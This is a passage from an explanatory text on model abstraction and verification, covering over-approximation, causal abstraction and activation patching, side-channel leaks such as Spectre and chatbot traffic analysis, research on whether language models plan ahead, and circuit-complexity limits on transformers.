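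The simplified light has no arrow from red to red, so it never shows red twice in a row. The real light can't either. If it could, the method would have put that arrow in the diagram. In general, every run of the real system appears in the simplified diagram, so the real system never does anything that the simplified one can't.

The simplified light can also stay at go forever by following the loop, which the real light can't do because yellow always leads to red. The merging makes this possible by removing the distinction between yellow and the other "go" state. For the same reason, the diagram can't be used to show that the light always returns to red, although the real one does. Clarke, Grumberg and Long prove that a claim about all possible runs holds of the original if it holds of the simplified model. A claim that fails in the simplified model may still hold of the original.

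The claim must also use only distinctions that the simplified model keeps. The red-and-go diagram can't show whether yellow always follows green, because it combines both into "go".

Engineers call a failure that exists only in the simplified model a false alarm. According to the online overview *Abstract Interpretation*, no tool can catch every fault, always finish and avoid false alarms for every program, though some tools produce few or none for particular families of programs. The usual remedy is to restore detail where the alarm arose. In the traffic light, the run "red, go, go" matches a real one (red, green, yellow), but a third "go" has no counterpart, so the software splits "go" into green and yellow. The resulting model is no simpler than the original light. On large designs, the method can stop long before all the detail is restored. Clarke and colleagues applied it to a Fujitsu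 chip design with about 500 latches, or one-bit memory cells, that two existing tools had failed to verify. Their program simplified 144 variables, refined the model three times and found a subtle error.

An over-approximation can be very crude and still be useful. Suppose the shop's harness passes every refund request through a few lines of code that refuse any amount above £100. An engineer can describe the network as something that may output any text. This ignores how the network behaves, but it is an over-approximation because everything the network writes is text. If she proves that no text can get a refund of more than £100 through the code, then the assistant can't do it either, however clever or badly trained the network is. This assumes that she has described the code correctly and that there is no other route to the payment system. The proof also doesn't rule out many smaller refunds,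 such as sixty of £90 each.

She can't use the same description to show that the assistant might ask for £5,000. Something that can output any text can ask for £5,000, but this network may never do so.

### What tests cover

A set of tests has the opposite strengths because it is an under-approximation, meaning it covers only part of what the system can do. One test in which the assistant invents a returns policy is enough to show that it can, but an assistant that passes every test may still invent one for the next customer.

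| Claim | True of an over-approximation | True of an under-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| "It never does X" | Holds of the real system | May fail outside the cases covered |
| "It can do X" | May be an artefact | Holds of the real system |

A clean test record can be evidence of how often the assistant fails, though it can't prove that it never does. If the assistant failed on 1 per cent of requests, its chance of passing 300 randomly chosen requests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 300 passes are fairly good evidence that it fails on less than 1 per cent of requests like those in the test. For a shop with 100,000 requests a month, that could still mean nearly a thousand failures a month. The figure also doesn't apply to people trying to make the assistant fail, because they don't choose requests at random.

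Many tests of AI systems are neither kind of approximation. A laboratory that tests the network without the shop's filter, search tool and access to payments will see replies that the filter would have stopped, so a failure it finds may not be a failure of the product. It will also miss anything the product can do only with the search tool and access to payments. Showing that the network can do something, or that it never does, therefore doesn't establish the same about the product without a further argument about the missing parts.

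### When merging states loses nothing

Some simplifications support claims of both kinds. Suppose a program only adds and multiplies whole numbers, and the simplified model keeps only the last digit of each. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors, so 7 × 8 and 137 × 2,048 both end in 6. Clarke, Grumberg and Long show that if the values a model merges behave alike under every operation the program uses, then a claim about the merged values is true of the simplified model exactly when it is true of the original. The condition fails if the program also checks which of two numbers is larger, since their last digits don't determine that.

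In their textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), John Kemeny and Laurie Snell described a similar condition for systems that change at random. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Kemeny and Snell asked when some of the states can be merged so that the result is still a Markov chain, and they called a chain lumpable if it allows this.

Suppose a chain has three states, A, B and C, and an observer's instrument shows B and C as one state, M. The chance of moving to A is 0.2 from B and 0.6 from C. If the system is in B with probability q, and otherwise in C, the chance of moving from M to A is 0.2q + 0.6(1 − q). Depending on q, this can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, so the merged description has no fixed transition probability from M to A.

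Suppose that A always leads to B, that B leads to A with probability 0.2 and otherwise to C, and that C leads to A with probability 0.6 and otherwise back to itself. An observer who sees both B and C as M finds that the chance of returning to A is 0.2 after the first step in M and 0.6 after each later one. As with Ashby's pendulum, the observer can account for the difference by recording another variable, in this case how long the system has been in M.

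An observer who doesn't do this can still estimate a single rate from a long record. In this chain, the system spends three-sevenths of its time in M in state B and four-sevenths in state C, so the estimate will be about 0.43. That is the correct average, but the chance at any particular step is never 0.43. If A began to lead to C instead of B, the system would never enter B, and the observer's rate would rise to 0.6 although nothing about B or C had changed.

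If the chance of moving to A is 0.4 from both B and C, it is 0.4 from M, the state that merges them, whatever happened before. The general condition is that for any two merged groups G and H, every state in G has the same total probability of moving into H. B and C can differ in other ways without making the merged description wrong. For example, B may lead to C more often than C leads to B.

Average scores for AI systems raise the same problem. Suppose that, in a test, an AI agent recovers from 43 per cent of its mistakes overall, but from 20 per cent of its mistakes in reading a file and 60 per cent of its mistakes in a web search. The overall figure will be right for a new group of users only if their tasks produce the two kinds of mistake in the same proportions. If the agent recovered equally often from both, the proportions wouldn't matter.

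### Intervening on a simplified model

A merged description may correctly predict how a system behaves when left alone but be wrong about what would happen if someone changed it, so causal claims need a stricter condition. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) use causal models, which consist of variables and equations that give each variable's value in terms of others. Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value and ignoring its usual equation.

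The condition compares two routes from the detailed model to the simplified one. Someone can intervene on the detailed model, see what happens and then simplify the result. Or she can simplify the intervention first and carry it out on the simplified model. If τ is the function that simplifies states and ω the one that simplifies interventions, then for every permitted intervention i

τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the simplified model.

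Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 voters and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The simplified model keeps only each group's total vote and who won. Running an advertisement in the full model and then adding up each group's votes gives the same totals, with the same probabilities, as running it in the simplified model. But the simplified model can't represent a change to a single voter's vote, so it supports claims about the effects of advertising but not about the effects of bribing one voter.

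They also warn against merging variables into a sum when different settings with the same sum produce different results. For example, if the rules gave one voter a veto, the totals would no longer determine who won.

Their example of a falling object shows that it can be less obvious which interventions are permitted. The detailed description gives the object's mass m, velocity v and height h, while the simplified one gives only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. An experimenter who sets the mass to 2 kilograms, the velocity to 3 metres per second and the height to 1 metre sets the energies to 9 and 19.62 joules. If she sets only the mass, the energies could be almost anything, depending on the velocity and height. The simplified description therefore can't be used to work out what would happen if the object were heavier.

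A match between two models means little if it covers few interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe one model in which X₁ determines X₂ and another in which they are independent. If the only permitted experiment on the second model sets both variables to the same value, the results match those of setting X₁ in the first. Under an earlier definition, each model counted as a version of the other. They rule this out by requiring τ to determine ω, so that nobody can choose the translation of interventions separately to make the models match.

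### Finding an algorithm in a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies the same condition to neural networks. A network's weights and the equations that use them already give a complete low-level account of it. Researchers want to know when a simple algorithm that people can understand is a faithful summary of that account. Networks are easier to study than brains, economies or the weather because an experimenter can measure and change every variable exactly.

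One algorithm for completing "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to" first works out whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other person. Here the giver is the second, so the answer is "Ann". In "Cara and Dev bought a lamp. Cara gave it to", the giver is the first. If an experimenter copies the value "first" from the run about Cara and Dev into the run about Ann and Ben, the algorithm will answer "Ben" instead.

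If the network works the same way, then copying the corresponding piece of its internal activity from one run to the other should also change its answer from "Ann" to "Ben". Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, a term that covers much of what researchers call activation patching. Researchers try many pairs of sentences and report how often the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's. The two rarely agree on every pair, and Millière and Buckner note that in practice researchers studying large language models look for an approximate match.

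The algorithm's variable seldom corresponds to a tidy group of artificial neurons, so it is hard to decide which part of the network's activity to change. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the numbers in one layer of the network into a new set of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. They change those numbers and then apply the map in reverse to put the altered activity back into the network.

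Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map may be any reversible function, passing this test is uninformative, because under certain assumptions any network can be perfectly matched to any algorithm that gives the same answers. They assume that each layer preserves all the information about the input, and that some setting of each layer can produce any required output. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, and the set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of all finite texts is. They argue that these conditions are realistic for language models, though they acknowledge exceptions.

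A layer that has lost no information about the sentence still contains everything needed to determine who gave the key. A powerful enough map can compute this itself, and then set the layer to whatever makes the rest of the network print the required name. In that case the algorithm is in the map, and the experiment would appear to find it in almost any network.

Researchers have found such maps in experiments. Sutter and colleagues used the name-completion task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger sizes learned the task, yet the researchers could match the algorithm to models of every size. For untrained networks with random weights, the match was perfect. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

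The problem remains even if a mapping must also be right about states the system never entered, as Chalmers argued in reply to Putnam. The maps in these experiments predict the results of interventions, at least those built from other inputs, so this kind of counterfactual test isn't enough without some limit on the map.

Researchers usually allow only linear maps. In these experiments, that means rotating or reflecting the list of numbers, so the map can compute little on its own. With linear maps, the match for the largest Pythia model came close to perfect only after full training and rose roughly in step with the model's performance. A match found this way gives us information about the network. The choice of map also affects where researchers think a variable is. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, the relevant variables seemed much harder to find in the third layer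 than in the earlier ones when researchers used linear maps, but the difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

Allowing only linear maps is justified only if the network stores the information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. They also found that linear maps sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the network got the answer right, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task. They recommend deciding case by case.

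The map should also work on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a powerful map on one set of names and tested it on another, the match became poor, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. So anyone who claims that a network uses a certain algorithm should report what kind of map was allowed and how well it scored on inputs unlike the training ones. Scoring the same method on an untrained network would show how much of the match the map could have produced by itself.

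### Why secrecy doesn't transfer

Over-approximations are good for proving that something never happens in any single run, but not for proving that a system never leaks a secret. A system keeps a secret if runs that differ only in the secret look the same to an outsider. Checking this requires comparing runs, and leaving out detail can make different runs look alike, which can hide a leak.

Suppose a program prints its secret bit, 0 or 1, and a simplified model specifies only that the program prints 0 or 1. The model is a correct over-approximation because it allows everything the real program does. In the model, either output is possible whatever the secret is, so nobody can work out the secret from the output. That result doesn't hold of the real program, because its output is the secret.

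A model can correctly describe how the output depends on the secret and still omit something an outsider can observe. A program might print "password incorrect" for every wrong guess but take slightly longer when the first letter is right. A description that lists only inputs and outputs will not show this leak, but someone who times the responses can work out the password one letter at a time.

This is roughly how computer processors came to leak data. Programmers describe a processor by its instruction set, which lists the instructions and what each does to the stored values. Real processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and restores the earlier values, so it still behaves as the instruction set specifies. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) introduced a class of attacks that exploit the work done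 on wrong guesses.

In a typical attack, a program checks that a requested position is inside a list before reading it. The attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor starts predicting that the check will succeed. The attacker then requests a position outside the list, where a secret is stored. Before the check has finished, the processor reads the secret and uses it to choose which of, say, 256 other memory locations to load. When the check fails, the processor undoes this work, but a copy of the loaded location remains in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. The attacker times how long each of the 256 locations takes to read, and the fast one reveals the secret. The survey *SoK* (2021) also describes how the processor erases the effects a programmer can see but leaves the cache changed.

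*Spectre Attacks* used the method to read the entire memory of a victim program written for the test. It also showed that code in a web page could use the method to get past the barrier that browsers put around such code. The instruction-set description was accurate about the values that programs are meant to see, but it was not an over-approximation of the hardware, because the hardware took steps that the description didn't contain. *Penetrating Shields* (2023) points out that such attacks can run parts of a program that should be unreachable. The machine running a program can therefore read outside a list even when a proof that the program never does so is correct for the program as written.

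A chatbot conversation can leak information in a similar way. Encryption hides the words, but not necessarily how much data passes or when. Many chatbots send their replies a little at a time as the network produces them, so anyone watching the connection sees a series of encrypted pieces that vary in size and timing. *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that these sizes and times can reveal the topic of a conversation. Earlier attacks used the lengths of tokens and the number of tokens in a reply. OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft Azure, xAI and Meta were among the companies that worked with the researchers to address the findings.

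A description of the chatbot as a sequence of tokens can't show this leak, because it leaves out network packets and their timing. The leak can occur even if the sequence is exactly right, the encryption is unbroken, and no reply mentions anything private. An evaluator could read every transcript and miss it, while someone on the same café Wi-Fi might learn from the encrypted traffic that a stranger is asking about a medical condition.

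## Does predicting the next word rule out planning ahead?

A poet writing a rhyming couplet often has the second rhyme in mind before starting the second line. People often conclude that a language model can't do anything similar, because it returns probabilities for one token at a time. Their argument has the three-line form described earlier: a language model only predicts the next word; nothing that only predicts the next word can plan ahead; so a language model can't plan ahead.

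Anyone who takes the second premise for granted commits the redescription fallacy. The best guess about the next word sometimes depends on what is likely to come after it. The premise is still natural to believe, because a plan concerns words that don't exist yet and predicting the next word seems to need only the words so far.

### Planned texts also have next-word probabilities

A basic rule of probability, the chain rule, breaks the probability of a whole text into a series of next-word probabilities:

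P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The rule holds for any source of text. A crime novelist might choose the murderer first and write towards the final chapter. Of all the novels she might have written, some fraction begin with "The", some fraction of those continue with "detective", and so on to the last page. A machine that drew one word at a time according to these fractions would produce each novel exactly as often as she would, so its plots would be as good as hers.

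But the machine couldn't look up the fractions in a record of past texts, because almost any passage longer than a few sentences is new. The chain rule doesn't specify how a network arrives at its probabilities, so it leaves open whether the network plans ahead.

In some sentences, correct prediction depends on a later word. Suppose people complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" 70 per cent of the time and "a bookkeeper" 30 per cent of the time. A good predictor must give "an" a probability of 0.7 and "a" a probability of 0.3, and it must be almost certain of the noun after seeing the article. "A" is much more common than "an" in English, so a predictor that ignored the noun would usually get this sentence wrong. The correct probability of "an" is the total probability of all the nouns that would take it.

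A probability of 0.7 for "an" doesn't amount to a plan to write "accountant". The 0.7 could be split between "accountant" and "auditor", or the network could have memorised the figure for this sentence. The model also can't have chosen one noun in advance, as a person might, because the harness makes the random choice and a model that gives "an" 0.7 must be able to continue with either noun. If such a model has a plan, it may consist of several candidates with different weights.

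### What next-word training can achieve in theory

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) starts from the chain rule, which expresses a document's probability as a product of next-token probabilities. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so a model's average next-token loss multiplied by the document's length equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole document. Training that scores a model token by token therefore also scores it on whole documents.

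But the right probabilities may be too hard to compute. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Someone free to write in any order could choose the primes first, multiply them and put the product at the start. A model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, and no known method does this quickly for very large numbers. So some texts are easy to write starting from the end but probably impossible for any practical next-word predictor to complete.

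Their main theorem is about tests that try to tell a model's writing from genuine text. Each test takes the start of a document and the next k tokens, and outputs yes or no to a question such as "Do these lines fail to rhyme?" According to the theorem, minimising next-token loss can produce a model for which every test below a certain size outputs yes at a rate within ε of its rate on genuine text. If ε is 0.05 and a test outputs yes for 10 per cent of genuine continuations, it must output yes for between 5 and 15 per cent of the model's.

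The proof supposes that some test does better than this by a margin α. A slightly larger model could then give less probability to the continuations the test flags, which would lower its next-token loss by at least α²/4k. The loss can't fall below zero, so it can drop by this much only a limited number of times. Once a slightly larger model would lower the loss by almost nothing, no test of the permitted size can have a large margin. This holds even if the people training the model don't know what the tests are.

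The theorem covers recurrent networks, which read a text in order while updating a memory of fixed size, whereas most current language models are transformers, which can look back directly at earlier positions. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for a network of a given size, which nobody can guarantee in practice. It sets no limit on differences that only a larger test, or one that reads more than k tokens, could detect. The model's running time may also grow exponentially with k. The larger model in the proof goes through every possible continuation of k tokens before it gives a probability for the next token. This is a crude way of looking ahead, and a trained network may do something quite different.

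The theorem gives a reason to doubt that next-word training prevents a model from writing text that stays coherent over long passages. Whether any existing model plans is a separate question, which researchers have tried to answer by looking inside the networks.

### The rabbit couplet

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected it to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. To check, they trained a second network to re-express the model's internal activity as "features", each tending to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break,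 before the model had written any of the second line.

When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. It also changed the words in the middle, dropping "like a", which prepares for a comparison with an animal. When they inserted a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. Altering the features had this effect only at the line break.

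This is good evidence that the model sometimes chooses an ending early and writes towards it. According to Anthropic, the team had set out to show that the model didn't plan, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method captures a fraction of the model's computation, so it may have missed plans in the other poems, or the model may not have planned them. The model's weights are also private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

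Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it pointed to a later word and suppressing it early changed the next word and at least one word in between, and removed the later word. No feature in this example met these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the very end, where the model seemed to combine the sound of "grab it" with the idea of a compulsion.

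The same small model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one of the problems Nainani and colleagues studied, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which meant writing "1" later in the line. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests. In other problems, and sometimes at the next token of the same problem, the model improvised. So one model can both plan and improvise, and two models can reach an equally good rhyme by different methods.

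### Rhymes and articles in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, developed a less demanding method and tried it on 23 models with public weights, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes. For a pair of rhymes such as "-ick" and "-ain", they averaged a model's activity at the end of each rhyme's lines and subtracted one average from the other. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line, a technique called steering. Without steering, after a line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote that a house had stood for years, "enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it wrote "enduring sun and rain" instead.

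Steering at the last word of the first line worked on all the models, and most of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. On its own, this is weak evidence of planning, because the second line has to rhyme with that word. Even a model that used "brick" only when producing the rhyme would switch to the new sound.

Maar and colleagues therefore needed evidence about the words in between. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to complete the rest. Even with nothing to rhyme with, every model supplied the original rhyme more often than chance. Second lines generated after steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the old one. This suggests that the rhyme influences the whole line, at least slightly, even in small models.

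The researchers also used pairs of nouns, such as "elephant" and "whale", that take different articles. Steering a model towards "whale" at the end of a question made "a" more likely and "an" less likely, before the model had written the noun. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. Under their definition of latent planning, a model plans only if it internally represents a later word and that representation causes it to write both the word (forward planning) and a suitable lead-up (backward planning). For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". This counts as backward planning only if the representation helps cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever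 the capital was.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. One task used sentences like the one about financial records. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. In this model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into other features that made "an" more likely. When they switched off the features for the planned word, the models did worse on nouns that take "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making these features five times stronger often corrected it, even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening randomly chosen features did not help.

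Hanna and Ameisen point out that the models also choose between "is" and "are" according to a number they have not yet written. In "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the right verb depends on the result of a subtraction. This is their reply to a possible objection that "an accountant" works like a single long word and so involves no planning, since "is 1" is unlikely to be a stock phrase.

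In the couplets, by contrast, the researchers found forward planning but little sign of backward planning. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, usually by a method that needs little foresight. Near the end of the second line, features that respond to the approaching line ending made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. Changing the rhyme features there changed the final word in the larger models, but the new second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original ones. While the researchers kept steering a model towards that rhyme, it was as likely to produce it after the original second line as after the altered one.

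Differences between the tests may partly explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that second lines lead up to their rhymes. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any hint of the rhyme had to come from the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, which gave the model another way to find the rhyme and let it rely less on the words leading up to it. A small amount of preparation could therefore show up in Maar and colleagues' test but not in Hanna and Ameisen's. The tests also used different sets of models and different ways of steering, which may have contributed to the discrepancy.

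### Information a model has but doesn't use

Other researchers have looked for plans with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. A probe may be able to predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model has chosen its rhyme by then. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) checked whether it had by using both probes and activation patching on the same 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

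The probes were trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on another 200. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word far better than probes at later positions in the second line. On ordinary prose, where nothing fixes a later word in advance, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

For the patching, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activity at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, generated the second line 20 times for each pair, and counted how often it rhymed with "fear". Patching at the line break worked in Gemma-3-27B, where the best layer gave the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78 per cent). The interval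 is wide because there were only five pairs.

Replacing the activity in every layer at the line break made Gemma-3-27B switch rhymes 67 per cent of the time, and no other model more than 7 per cent of the time. Replacing it at the last word of the first line instead made Qwen3-32B switch 76 per cent of the time and the largest Llama model 75 per cent. Those two models had information about the rhyme at the line break, but they seemed to rely on that last word.

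A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, because the network copies a great deal from one position to another. A transformer's attention heads, the components that bring information forward from earlier positions, may carry "fright" to the line break even if nothing later uses it from there. Similarly, the shop's assistant could record every customer's name in a log that no other part of the system opens. Someone searching the log would find the name, but changing it there would not affect the replies.

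The probe can also infer the upcoming word itself. If it can detect the word "fright" and has learned from its training couplets that "night" often follows, it can predict "night" even if the model has not yet selected that word. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

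Patching comes closer to showing what a model uses, but it also has weaknesses. Ma and Rui acknowledge that a representation may affect the output when an experimenter inserts it, even if it doesn't do so in normal use. A failed patch can also mislead if a model holds two copies of the same information and can use either. Maar and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma-3-27B. When they blocked the model's access to the last word or the line break alone, it still rhymed well, but it rhymed badly when they blocked both.

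The verdict on a model therefore depends on what a study counts as planning.

| Study | What counts as planning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature for a later word changes the next word, a word in between and the later word | Gemma-2-2B plans in some code but improvises the carrot couplet |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the second line leads up to it | All 23 models plan |
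| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation of a later word causes both that word and its lead-up | Qwen-3 14B plans articles but shows little backward planning in couplets |
| Ma and Rui | Replacing the activity at the line break redirects the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B has a planning site there |

Qwen3-32B counts as a planner in the second row of the table but has no planning site at the line break in the fourth. The measurements are compatible, because both studies could change the model's rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line, and neither found a pronounced effect at the line break. The studies differ on whether a model that keeps using the word it has to rhyme with is planning or just retaining its instructions. The location of the effect can't settle this, because a model could use the first line at every step to shape the whole second line, or it could store the rhyme at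 the line break and use it only for the last word.

The original argument is that no next-word predictor can plan, so one clear exception would refute it. The couplets in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the articles in Qwen-3 14B are good candidates, because in both cases researchers changed a representation of a later word and an earlier word changed. These plans extend over a few words, in models much less capable than the leading ones of 2026, so they are poor evidence about whether a model can organise a long argument or a week's deliveries. Researchers test those abilities with separate planning benchmarks.

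### What the predictor description gets right

Describing a language model as a next-word predictor can still help us identify where it is likely to make mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what habits a system would acquire from learning to predict internet text. ("Autoregression" means predicting each item in a sequence from the earlier ones.) They expected a model to be more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

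Decoding a simple cipher is one of these tasks. If each letter has been moved 13 places along the alphabet, moving it back gives the answer, whether that is an ordinary sentence or a random string of words. A statistical system may also be influenced by how common the answer is in its training text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model decodes imperfectly and its evidence from the letters favours the right sentence over a wrong one by 5 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common in the training text, the combined odds under Bayes' rule are 4 to 1 in favour of the wrong sentence. If the right sentence is 20 times as common instead, the odds are 100 to 1 in its favour.

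McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, on eleven tasks. On one task, decoding a cipher, GPT-4 was correct 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. On another, reversing a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent.

They also predicted that a model would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. Similarly, a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places is over 100 times as common on the internet as one that shifts them by 12. In one example using the rarer cipher, GPT-4 replaced a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning with a fluent one about the apocalypse.

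The figures are now out of date, but the method is still useful. McCoy and colleagues started from a partial description of the system and derived a prediction that could have turned out false. They acknowledged that the description left out the later training that turns a predictor into an assistant, but argued that the first stage of training was a reasonable place to start because it is much longer. Their conclusion was modest enough for the description to support. They expected accuracy to fall when the answer was improbable, but did not claim that a next-word predictor could never decode a cipher.

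*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated many of the tests on OpenAI's o1, a model trained specifically to reason. The model did much better than its predecessors but still showed the same kinds of sensitivity to probability, which suggests that traces of next-word training can survive a good deal of further training. This is weak evidence about the models of 2026, which have had two more years of development, so anyone who wants to rely on the effect today should measure it again.

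### Counting letters

Some of a next-word predictor's odd mistakes have causes other than predicting words. The miscounted r's in "strawberry", mentioned earlier, have more to do with tokens. The model receives each token as an identification number, such as 18772 for "berry" (an invented figure), which doesn't show the token's letters. To answer correctly, the model must have learned each token's spelling from other text, such as spelling lessons or discussions of rhymes, and must then add up the r's.

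A model trained on single characters would also learn to predict what comes next, but it would receive every r separately. The description "next-word predictor" therefore leaves out the main cause of the difficulty.

Letter counting can also go wrong because some answers are more probable than others. McCoy and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a piece of text. It was right when the answer was 30, but when the answer was 29 it still replied 30, which is much more common in ordinary writing. They attribute this error to the answer's probability and list sensitivity to tokenisation as a separate effect.

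An evaluator can separate the two causes by changing one at a time. Putting spaces between the letters usually gives the model each letter as its own token, so if accuracy then rises, tokenisation was part of the problem. If, in most of the remaining mistakes, the model gives a common number in place of a rarer one, the probability of the answer is likely a cause as well.

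## Do proven limits on a single step apply to a whole answer?

The claim that a next-word predictor can't plan ahead had no proof behind it, but two other arguments about single steps start from sound mathematics. One concerns how much a network can compute in one forward pass, and the other concerns how small chances of error build up over many tokens. People often state both as limits on language models in general, although a model in use takes many steps and can read what it has already written.

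### What one pass can compute

Suppose the shop keeps five parcels, A to E, on shelves 1 to 5, and a clerk receives a list of swaps: shelves 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, and so on. Each swap is a permutation, a rearrangement of the same objects. Composing the list means finding the single rearrangement with the same effect as all the swaps in order. A clerk who carries them out one at a time needs 1,000 steps for 1,000 swaps. A transformer that must answer immediately goes through its layers once, and the number of layers is the same for ten swaps as for a million.

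*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) makes this contrast precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit consists of simple gates joined by wires, with no loops, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1, so a single gate can decide a majority vote. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that doesn't depend on the input's length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.

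Each layer of a transformer processes every position in the text at once by adding, multiplying and dividing numbers of limited precision. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can do all of this arithmetic, so a fixed number of layers needs only a fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal use this to prove that whatever a transformer computes in one pass lies in TC⁰, assuming that the number of bits in each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than is practical.

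Some tasks that look sequential are in TC⁰ because they have a shortcut. To find out whether a lamp is on after 1,000 presses of its switch, one can count the presses and ignore their order. Rearrangements of four parcels have a more complicated shortcut, but nobody has found one for five. The clerk could save time by sharing the work with colleagues. One combines the first two swaps, another combines the next two, and so on, and they then combine the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million, so the depth still grows slowly with the length of the list.

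David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. If a fixed depth were enough for this problem, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. The claim that one pass can't compose long lists of permutations therefore depends on a conjecture.

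The theorem also doesn't give the length at which a particular network will fail. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their limits concern exact solutions and sufficiently long inputs. If each layer could do one round of pairing, a twenty-layer network could handle a million swaps. Trained networks may do far worse. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to compose permutations of five objects and answer directly. Accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5.

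### The same task with the working written down

Now suppose the model may write down the order of the parcels after each swap, starting from ABCDE.

| Swap | Order the model writes |
|---|---|
| Shelves 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| Shelves 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| Shelves 1 and 3 | ACBDE |
| Shelves 4 and 5 | ACBED |

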